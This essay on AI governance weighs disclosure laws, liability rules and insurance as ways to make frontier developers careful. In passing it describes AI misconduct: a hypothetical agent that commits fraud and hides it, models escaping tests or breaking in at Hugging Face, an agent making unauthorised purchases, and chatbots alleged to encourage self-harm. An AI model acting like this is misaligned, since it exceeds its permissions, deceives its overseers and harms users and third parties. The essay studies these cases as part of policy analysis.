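A developer can publish a bad plan and follow it. For example, it might promise only to "consider appropriate measures" if its model could attack a hospital. That promise would be almost impossible to break, whereas a company that set a precise limit could be penalized for crossing it. A law that makes companies follow their own plans therefore gives them a reason to promise less, unless customers, journalists or officials punish vagueness.

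It may also be hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The advocacy group also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

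Bommasani and colleagues accept much of this. They discuss the danger of "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real change, and they conclude from the tobacco case that companies can mislead the public even when good evidence is available. They propose publishing information where outsiders can challenge it, deciding in advance how officials will use it, and having independent experts check the companies' claims. They also want legal protection for researchers who test models without the developer's permission.

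Illinois has taken up part of this advice. From 2028, an outside auditor will check each large developer's compliance every year, which should make it harder for a company to ignore its own plan. But a developer with low standards could still pass, because an audit of compliance does not necessarily show that the plan is good enough. A draft federal bill would go further and have licensed private verifiers judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. Somebody would then have to decide what counts as adequate, a decision legislators could postpone under disclosure laws.

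### Whether disclosure leads to heavier rules

Opponents of regulation have the opposite worry, that a modest disclosure law will lead to more regulation. Events since 2025 give them some support. California allowed 15 days to report most serious incidents, New York allowed only 72 hours, and Illinois added audits. In December 2026, California legislators were considering the Assure Act, which would put outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Singer and colleagues say that SB 53 should not be the last step.

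These laws also affect companies well beyond the states that pass them. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer is unlikely to write a separate safety plan for a state such as Texas, so a requirement in one large state can in effect apply nationwide without a vote in Congress.

Demand for heavier rules predates California's disclosure law, SB 53. The earlier SB 1047 would have introduced new liability for developers, and Newsom's veto and the later amendments moved California towards lighter regulation. Without a disclosure law, legislators would still have heard about the 2026 break-ins and might have responded with something harsher. The free-market American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for detailed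 rules to keep up.

Whether the expansion is a problem depends on the reasons for it. If reports show that developers repeatedly miss dangerous behaviour, stricter rules are a sensible response. If they show that a duty produces only paperwork, legislators should remove it. Opponents are right to doubt that legislators will remove duties as often as they add them, because the laws require companies to report accidents but require no one to report the useful products that a rule delayed. California could correct some of that bias by having officials publish the burdens of each duty alongside what they learned from it.

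## Whether liability can make developers careful enough

A disclosure law can reveal that a developer was careless, while liability makes the developer compensate the people it hurt. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, is the classic comparison of liability with advance rules. It considers who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

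He found that societies had mostly sorted their risks sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI is hard to sort this way, because the same model could mislead one patient about a drug and help a criminal attack many hospitals at once.

### Applying Shavell's tests to AI

Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the basic theory. Suppose a developer spends x on precautions, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The total expected cost to society is

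x + p(x)h

Under strict liability the developer pays for both its precautions and the harm from accidents, so the level of spending on precautions that is cheapest for the developer is also best for society. Under negligence it pays for the harm only if it spent less on precautions than the courts consider reasonable. If the courts set that level correctly, the developer will choose it, because spending less would make it liable for accidents and spending more would gain it nothing.

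Liability has an advantage when companies understand their risks better than officials do, as frontier developers generally do. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, adds that legislators need some agreement on how dangerous AI is before they can write sensible rules, whereas a court only has to deal with an injury that has already happened. But developers judge the threat of a lawsuit by their own estimate of the risk, so liability does least to restrain the most overconfident companies. A developer that thinks a disaster is ten times less likely than it really is will value precautions against it at a tenth of their worth.

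The threat of liability is also weak if victims are unlikely to sue. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that if a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The 17 organisations that a criminal robbed with Anthropic's coding tool might easily have missed the tool's role if Anthropic had not investigated. A victim who does find out must still show how the developer's decisions led to the injury, and other companies may have modified the model before the injury happened. Some harms, such as election interference, may not give any one person a case worth bringing.

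Shavell's remedy for missed cases is to raise the damages in the others. If an injurer pays for a harm h in only a fraction q of cases, damages of h/q restore the right incentive. For example, if each attack on a hospital did $30 million of harm and victims could win only one case in five, courts would have to award $150 million in each successful case. Larger awards are harder to pay, though, so this remedy works best for moderate harms.

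Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits use up a dollar or more in legal and other expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim. Liability can still be cheaper than regulation, because courts examine a company's conduct only after somebody gets hurt. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2013) shows that courts can therefore also examine conduct in more detail than inspectors would. The saving is large when regulators would otherwise have to inspect millions of drivers, but it matters less for frontier AI, where the drafters of the EU's code expected the strictest duties to cover only 5 to 15 companies.

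### When the damage exceeds what a company can pay

The most serious problem with liability is that a company may cause more damage than it can pay for. Such a company is called judgment-proof, and the damage beyond what it can pay for has no effect on its decisions.

Suppose a $200 million precaution would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.2%. The expected harm falls from $1 billion to $200 million, so society saves $800 million by spending $200 million. But if the company can lose only $10 billion, its own expected loss falls from $100 million to $20 million. It would save only $80 million, so it declines to spend the $200 million. The precaution is worth the money to the company only if it has at least $25 billion to lose, because 0.8% of $25 billion is $200 million.

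Google's parent company, Alphabet, has far more than that to lose, so liability could persuade it to buy this precaution. A startup with an equally dangerous model would not buy it. Even Alphabet could not pay the damages for a pandemic that killed millions of people. Van der Merwe and colleagues also note that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider full liability unfair.

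One response is to require companies to hold enough assets before they take the risk. A $25 billion minimum would fix the incentive in this example, but it would also shut out nearly every startup. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) also considers compulsory insurance, which can make more money available to victims.

Regulators could instead require the $200 million precaution. This would work whatever the company's wealth, but regulators would have to know that the precaution was worthwhile. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) found that using both systems is generally better than relying on either. Regulation sets a minimum for companies that could not pay or that nobody would sue, and liability gives the others a reason to do more when they know of a danger that officials have missed. Van der Merwe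 and colleagues reach a similar view of AI. They would choose regulation if they could have only one, but they think lawsuits can substitute for it until it arrives and support it afterwards.

### What strict liability would add

Weil favours strict liability partly because courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a model at all.

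Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. In the disaster example, the precaution leaves an expected harm of $200 million. Suppose the model would earn $300 million before the cost of the precaution and bring no other benefit. Releasing it would then leave society $100 million worse off, counting both the precaution and the remaining harm. Under negligence, a developer that could pay for the disaster would still release the model, because it would buy the precaution, owe nothing if the disaster happened anyway, and make $100 million. Under strict liability, the same developer would expect to lose $100 million and would not release it.

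However, strict liability does not solve the problem of ability to pay. A developer with only $10 billion to lose would skip the precaution, accept an expected loss of $100 million and release the model for an expected profit of $200 million.

Strict liability could also discourage developers from releasing models that do more good than harm. If AI developers capture only about 2% of the value they create, as Nordhaus found for earlier inventors, they would pay for all the harm while collecting little of the benefit. Weil thinks fears that liability will slow innovation are overstated, since AI's promise will still attract investment. This argument is more convincing for a popular coding assistant than for a free medical tool whose benefits go mostly to patients.

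Judges are unlikely to make this change on their own. American courts mostly reserve strict liability for unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. They are reluctant to add new activities to this category and rarely apply this kind of liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control.

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would make a narrower change. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides to send fraudulent emails and steal people's identities, and hides what it is doing. The user did nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the victims could make the developer pay by showing that the agent's conduct would be unlawful if a person did it, and that neither the user nor any company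 that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it.

The bill would help people harmed by an AI agent that misbehaves on its own. But a hospital attacked by someone using AI would still have to prove that the developer was negligent, because the attacker intended the harm.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposed a more unusual answer to the judgment-proof problem in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, normally to punish malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would also allow them when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked causing a disaster it could not pay for. The developer would then pay for part of that risk before any disaster happened.

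In the earlier example, the company can pay only $10 billion of a $100 billion disaster. Without the precaution, the expected unpaid harm is 1% of the remaining $90 billion, or $900 million. Suppose there is also a 20% chance of a near miss, such as an escaped model that does $5 million of damage, and the precaution cuts this chance to 4%. If courts awarded punitive damages of $4.5 billion for a near miss ($900 million divided by 20%), the precaution would save the company another $720 million on average. Added to the original $80 million, that makes $800 million, exactly what the precaution saves society. Even an award of $750 million would be just enough to make the precaution worth buying.

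The calculation works only if near misses are much more common than disasters and the same precautions prevent both. If a developer could cheaply prevent small escapes without making a disaster less likely, it would do that instead. The court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, the same estimate that investors and regulators lack. And somebody has to suffer enough damage to bring a case, so an escape that hurt nobody might never reach a judge, even if it revealed a great deal about the danger.

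The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be acceptable. An award of $4.5 billion for $5 million of damage would be 900 times the compensation, while nine times would be only $45 million. The Court has sometimes also considered the harm that might have happened, which gives Weil's proposal some support, but judges would have to accept basing a very large award on a hypothetical loss.

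### Threats, immunity and compensation funds

Most AI accidents will be much smaller than catastrophes. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for Americans for Responsible Innovation, leaves catastrophes aside and compares three ways to deal with harm from AI agents: the threat of lawsuits, immunity for companies that meet certain conditions, and a fund that pays victims regardless of who was at fault.

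In one of Haykel's examples, a journalist logged his OpenAI agent in to his grocery account, and it spent $31.43 on eggs and delivery without his permission. When the user has contributed to the loss, the result of a lawsuit can depend heavily on where it takes place. Suppose a user loses $100,000 because of an agent, and a court blames the user and the developer equally. By Haykel's count, the user could recover $50,000 in 35 states and nothing in 10 others. In another four states and Washington, D.C., a user who was only 1% to blame would get nothing.

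Haykel suggests that if an agent departed from published best practice, courts should presume that the developer was at fault unless it proves otherwise. This would help victims who cannot see inside the model. It would also put pressure on developers, who can usually prevent the harm most cheaply because they control the training and the safeguards.

The opposite approach is to give developers immunity. Under the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in 2025, a developer would not have to pay for its model's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it. In return, the developer would have to publish and update documents on the model's training data, limitations, known failures and safeguards. It would lose this protection, called a safe harbour, if it stopped disclosing this information or acted recklessly or fraudulently.

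If a doctor followed a model's bad advice about a dose, the patient would have to sue the doctor. Doctors would then have a strong reason to choose accurate models and read the documents, and their demands could pressure developers. But this works only if doctors understand the documents and have better models to choose from. Haykel warns that these disclosures have no mature standards, so professionals could take on the legal risk while relying on incomplete or outdated information. The Act also does nothing for a hospital under cyberattack, because the attacker is not a licensed professional making an honest mistake.

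Other safe harbours could be narrower. Legislators could cap damages, but a cap creates the same problem as a developer's inability to pay, because the developer has no financial reason to prevent losses above it. Haykel also suggests limiting immunity to claims by customers who agreed to use the product, which would leave the hospital's patients free to sue. A California proposal, SB 813, offered developers a defence in return for private certification.

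A compensation fund can pay victims much faster than a court can. The US vaccine injury programme, one such fund, has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. But a developer has less reason to be careful if a shared fund pays for its accidents. If membership is voluntary, the safest developers may also leave rather than subsidise the others. Haykel thinks the US oil-spill fund is a better model. It can pay victims when the polluter cannot or will not, and then tries to recover the money from the polluter. A similar AI fund would still give developers a reason to be careful, as long as they could afford to repay it.

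### Technical standards as evidence of reasonable care

Until an industry has agreed standards, a negligence case can depend on competing expert testimony about what a reasonable company would have done. Companies also cannot be sure what courts will expect. Shavell notes that this uncertainty can lead them to take too much care as well as too little.

A technical standard can influence courts even if no law requires companies to follow it. Suppose a standard said that developers should test whether a model can break into hospital networks, and most companies followed it. If one developer skipped the test and a criminal then used its model to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers could cite the skipped test as strong evidence of negligence. If the developer had broken a safety law meant to prevent such attacks, a court might treat that as conclusive evidence of negligence. The hospital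 would still have to show that the test would have led the developer to prevent the attack.

Following the standard would strengthen a developer's defence but not guarantee its success. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners responsible, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI companies therefore cannot count on escaping liability by agreeing on a weak standard, unless legislators grant them immunity for following it.

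The safety plans that California, New York and Illinois require could help courts identify common practice. If most of the plans include a particular test, a developer that skipped it will find it harder to argue that the test was unreasonable or that nobody had thought of it.

### American and European approaches to defective AI

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether software is a product. This matters because people injured by a defective product can often sue under rules that are stricter for its maker than ordinary negligence. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the question for AI by classifying AI systems as products. It would create a federal right to sue their developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. It would also prevent developers from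 using their terms of service to escape responsibility.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI systems, that reaches the market after that date. A maker has to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the maker was not careless. The victim still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but courts can order the maker to hand over evidence once a claim looks plausible. If the maker refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if the victim shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

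The American bill is closer to negligence in design cases, because liability would depend largely on whether the developer could reasonably have made the product safer. But it would let the federal and state attorneys general sue, as well as injured people, which could help when an AI system harms many people slightly. The European directive gives individuals more help proving their claims but does not let companies make claims. If a defective model contributed to a cyberattack on a hospital, an injured patient could sue the developer under the directive, even though a criminal also caused the harm. The hospital would have to sue under another law to recover the cost of its computers.

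The directive generally lets a company escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Developers of frontier models might rely on this exception often, because engineers cannot yet predict everything a neural network will do. A court would have to decide whether the defect was undiscoverable or the developer had not tested for it.

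### Chatbot cases in American courts

Most of the early injury cases concern harm to a chatbot's users or to people close to them. A mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design and was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the death.

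OpenAI faces many more cases. In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, encouraged suicidal thoughts and gave people information about self-harm. Five of the eight cases discussed in the request to group the lawsuits involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

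Two other early rulings also left the main question open. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a case over whether ChatGPT had contributed to the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother. The judge doubted that a separate state case against OpenAI over her death would resolve everything in the federal one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The same day a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That order shows that a court can act before harm occurs when a likely victim knows she is in danger.

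These cases suit liability better than a catastrophe would. The victim and the developer are identifiable, OpenAI could afford to pay, and a saved conversation may show what the chatbot told the user. Causation can still be hard to prove, because a person in distress may have been at risk for other reasons.

A lawsuit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University is closer to the hospital example, because the people harmed were not the chatbot's users. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often excuse a company for a criminal's misuse of its product if the misuse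 was unforeseeable. Developers' published warnings about misuse could weaken that defence.

State governments are also suing. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also cite its models' break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. State lawsuits could therefore bring near misses to court even when no injured person sues. But a company can limit its exposure to such lawsuits by promising less, as it can with published safety plans.

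### How to tell whether lawsuits change conduct

In August 2025 the family of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. The same day, the company published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including ways to make emergency services easier to reach, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The lawsuit may have prompted the post, but so may bad publicity or work already under way.

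Researchers could learn more by repeatedly testing how different companies' chatbots respond to users in distress. If a company's chatbot improved after victims sued the company, and similar companies' chatbots did not improve, the lawsuit would be a likely cause. This comparison could miss part of the effect, though, because a company may improve its product after seeing a competitor sued. Researchers could also compare harms that often lead to lawsuits with equally serious harms that rarely do. If developers made much faster progress on the harms that often lead to lawsuits, and press coverage of the two kinds was similar, that would be good evidence that liability makes developers more careful.

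To find out whether liability affects catastrophic risks, researchers would need to study how developers respond to near misses. A court ruling that made a developer pay heavily for a model's escape would be a useful test, especially if developers then spent more on secure test environments or delayed models they could not contain. Internal documents, which lawsuits can force companies to produce, could show whether legal costs influenced those decisions. But most viable injury claims settle before a judgment, and a settlement can keep the documents out of public view.

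## Whether insurers can price AI risk and enforce care

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites some estimates that liability insurers pay about 90% of the money that successful injury claimants receive. A developer with a good policy may therefore worry less about losing a lawsuit than about what its insurer charges and demands. An insurer can also examine a developer before anyone gets hurt, which courts seldom do.

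### How an insurer can act as a regulator

Suppose a developer wants insurance in case its model escapes from a test and damages hospitals' computers. The insurer estimates how likely an escape is and how much the claims would cost, then sets the premium. To make that estimate, it can inspect the developer's records or hire hackers to attack the test environment. It can then refuse to sell a policy, or it can set conditions, such as a test network with no route to the internet, and leave the developer to pay the first few million dollars of any loss. During the year, it can check that the network is still isolated, and it can reject a claim if the developer broke the conditions.

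Refusing to insure an activity can work like a ban. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Iran's oil exports. Nearly every major oil port requires tankers to carry liability insurance, so when the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil in 2012, Iran's exports plummeted.

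Insurers do this work because every accident they prevent after selling a policy saves them money, as Cristian Trout explains in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). Trout, who also wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund his research.

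In the liability example, a developer with only $10 billion to lose had no reason to spend $200 million to cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.2%. If it had to insure the whole loss, the precaution would lower its premium by at least $800 million.

This works only if the insurer can see whether the developer took the precaution. If it can't, insurance may make matters worse, because a developer whose insurer pays for accidents has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard.

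Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most insurance. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance of facing a $1 billion claim and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. The expected cost is $10 million for the careless developer and $1 million for the careful one. An insurer that couldn't tell them apart would have to charge each $5.5 million to break even. The careful developer might then go without insurance, leaving the insurer with $5.5 million in premiums to cover an expected cost of $10 million. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, found possible evidence of adverse selection in a 2025 survey of 600 business customers in six countries. Those that had suffered severe failures of generative AI were more interested in insuring against them.

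### Fire codes, crash tests and the dispute over cyber insurance

In 1896 American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association, which writes model safety codes. The codes have legal force only where a state or city adopts them. Most states and cities do, partly because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its codes and set their prices accordingly.

Car insurers paid for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which dates from 1959. For decades its crash-test ratings have influenced how carmakers design their cars. The insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout thinks this work contributed to the 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century, though better roads and medicine must have helped too. No single driver would have paid for crash tests that benefit everyone, but a few insurers that covered most of the market could agree to share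 the cost.

Fires and crashes are common, so fire and car insurers, unlike AI insurers, could learn from their own claims which buildings and cars were dangerous. Even with that data, insurance had mixed effects on drivers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance, but also a study in which drivers who let their insurers monitor them became 30% safer.

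Cyber insurance is a closer match for AI, and experts disagree about its record. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered specialists to discuss how to expand the market, hoping that insurers would identify the best defences and reward customers for using them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers never did this. Most sent customers a long questionnaire about security but then set premiums by revenue and industry, so a hospital that spent heavily on better defences would pay much the same as one that did not.

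In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff add that competition discouraged inspections, since customers could move to an insurer that asked fewer questions. After a breach, the lawyers that insurers supplied sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, in case victims used the findings in court. This could reduce what the insurer had to pay, but it also left no record of evidence that might have prevented the next attack.

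Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire, and they have agreed to require certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

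Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet the industry's losses came to only 32.4% of its premiums. But profit shows only that insurers charged enough, and many policies excluded the worst disasters. It doesn't show that hospitals became harder to attack. The security controls that insurers require are better evidence that insurance improves safety, although a company can turn on multi-factor authentication and still overlook an old account. Trout's fallback argument is that even a crude premium rises as a company does more business, so it could slow reckless expansion, although it wouldn't reward care.

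### Why insurers are withdrawing from AI

In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. A CSIS report argues that insurance has become the most important regulator of how American businesses use AI, and is "regulating by withdrawal". More than 60 insurers have filed for exclusions. W.R. Berkley's proposed exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a hospital could lose its cover because an opposing lawyer mentioned AI. But insurers might not apply the exclusions that regulators approve, and AIG says it has no current plans to use its own. CSIS received money from Fathom for the report, which endorses Fathom's proposal for licensed verifiers.

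The insurance industry has long used nine tests to decide whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI in October 2025, and describes its ratings as subjective. According to CSIS's detailed discussion, AI failed three tests, struggled with five and passed one. In its list of key judgments, CSIS instead counts six tests as at risk and gives a different third failure, but the Geneva Association's own summary supports the detailed discussion.

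The largest possible loss from AI is too big to insure, because a fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. An insurer can survive a fire at one hospital because the others keep paying premiums. The average loss from AI is also too large and too unpredictable. Air Canada's chatbot cost it 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Finally, insurers often can't see which models a business runs or whether its safeguards exist, so they can't control moral hazard or adverse selection.

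Companies that do sell AI cover offer small amounts. Specialist policies stop at $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to about $300 million. Both are far below the $25 billion at which the precaution in the liability example becomes worthwhile. The table shows how much that precaution would lower the premium for different amounts of cover, counting only expected claims.

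| Amount of cover | Premium without the precaution | Premium with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million (largest specialist policies) | $500,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| $300 million (OpenAI, reportedly) | $3 million | $600,000 | $2.4 million |
| $25 billion | $250 million | $50 million | $200 million |

No developer would spend $200 million to save $2.4 million on its premium. Frontier developers also continue to operate despite the shortage of insurance, while facing claims far larger than their policies cover. Anthropic is paying its settlement from its own funds.

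Smaller companies have less choice. Under its standard contract, OpenAI generally owes a business customer no more than the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a model makes a dangerous mistake when summarising patients' records, the hospital that used it may have to pay most of the damages, and the hospital's insurer may have excluded AI from its coverage. Some hospitals might respond by using AI less, which would reduce accidents but wouldn't make the models safer.

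The retreat may not last. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that these worries will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market should develop, as one did for cyber risk. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy the following month. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, while frontier models change in months.

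### When insurance reduces harm

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that insurance can make a company safer only if the company was taking too little care beforehand. Otherwise the insurer has nothing to correct, and moral hazard can only make the company less safe. Frontier developers plausibly do take too little care, since they are racing one another, could not pay for a catastrophe and often have optimistic founders.

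The insurer must then reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it. Trout expects the most effort from a specialised insurer that covers a few large customers and has a lot of its own money at stake. If it covers catastrophes, it has to study what causes them in advance because it can't wait to learn from claims. He would prefer a single insurer for frontier AI, because competitors could otherwise copy its safety research and undercut its prices.

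Whether insurers enforce care also depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, an insurer can save money by helping a developer hide evidence of carelessness, or by keeping the whole industry's standards low. Under strict liability, preventing accidents is the better investment. After American employers became clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025) on a draft of California's expert report warn that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that isn't liable for harm has little to insure.

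Insurers can do less about crime. Criminals can't insure themselves against the consequences of their own attacks, and they change their methods, which makes past claims a poor guide to future ones. Insurance is therefore better suited to accidents, such as a model escaping, than to crimes, such as someone using a model to rob a hospital.

Nuclear power offers the best evidence that insurers can price a rare catastrophe. By the 1970s they estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report estimated once in 20,000 years. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums to what it finds. Insurers have done much worse with dangers they had not considered. After the 11 September 2001 attacks cost them $32.5 billion, they quickly limited terrorism cover or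 stopped selling it.

Insurers' ability to price AI risk and enforce care depends largely on whether they can judge developers' safeguards better than cyber insurers judged their customers'. Trout is hopeful because testers can cheaply attack a live model, whereas they can't attack a live reactor. But testers need access, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate the most capable models because developers restricted access to them and public tests were outdated. Schwarcz and Wolff also doubt that insurers would know which safeguards to demand when experts disagree. They would rather have governments require audits, tests and incident reports, though they admit that regulators face many of the same difficulties.

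### Compulsory cover for developers

A developer has no financial reason to insure losses it could never pay, so supporters want to make insurance compulsory. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has called for a mandate modelled on the one for nuclear power.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that a broad insurance mandate with limits of about $100 million would achieve little. Insurers would compete for customers without studying the risk closely, and would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The biggest companies would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.

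Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to insure against specified catastrophes for at least $2 billion, and would forbid them from using captives. Congress would have to name the catastrophes and set the amount. Officials would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and could force insurance companies to cover the risk jointly if that failed. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest few would voluntarily offer much more than $500 million.

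A $2 billion policy would be 40 times the largest specialist policy, but still too small to make the precaution in the liability example worth its cost to the developer. The precaution would lower the premium by $16 million. With the $80 million the developer already stood to save, the total saving would be $96 million, less than half the precaution's cost. The policy would have to cover $15 billion for the savings to match that cost.

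An insurer could get around this by refusing to cover a developer without the precaution. But in a competitive market, another insurer could drop the condition and charge $16 million more, which the developer would gladly pay. An insurer with no competitors could insist on the precaution, but since the law would forbid developers to operate without cover, its refusal would have the same effect as a government agency refusing a licence, and the insurer would not answer to voters.

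### A federal backstop

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with the risk of nuclear accidents, which was too large for private insurers. Each nuclear operator carries its own insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, and the federal government backs both. In July 2026 a group from AIUC, other insurance businesses, Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND outlined a version for AI, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

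Shared payments would give developers a reason to watch each other. Suppose five developers each owed exactly $5 billion after a disaster at any one of them. The $200 million precaution would save the developer that took it $40 million on average, too little to justify buying it. But it would save the other four a combined $160 million, so they would have a strong reason to inspect that developer and help pay for the precaution.

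CSIS, which supports such a backstop, acknowledges that the nuclear scheme fits AI poorly. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, at known sites and under one regulator, whereas a faulty model could harm thousands of unrelated businesses. Congress would have to decide in advance what counts as a single disaster and who certifies it. After the 2017 NotPetya attack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over $1.4 billion of damage and whether the attack was an act of war. They settled in January 2024.

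CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop but introduce it in stages, once there is enough data to set its terms. It argues that the scheme would cost nothing if no catastrophe occurred, but this overlooks the moral hazard of promising taxpayers' money in advance. Trout responds that governments would probably rescue victims and important industries anyway, so they should charge for the guarantee and attach conditions to it. The government has earned modest fees under Price-Anderson.

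### A shared record of incidents

An incident database would require much less of government. CSIS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to collect anonymous reports that companies volunteer, as NASA has done for aviation since 1976. It also wants Congress to require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Insurers could then estimate how often AI fails in hospitals and what the failures cost. Schwarcz and Wolff also favour compulsory reports, and note that Congress did not require broad reporting of cyber incidents until 2022, after years of hoping that insurers would gather the data.

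CSIS proposes barring the use of the compulsory reports in lawsuits. Companies would probably report more honestly, but injured patients would lose a source of evidence. That would weaken the liability that gives developers a reason to buy insurance. Congress could limit this effect by protecting only the report and still letting courts use the company's original records.

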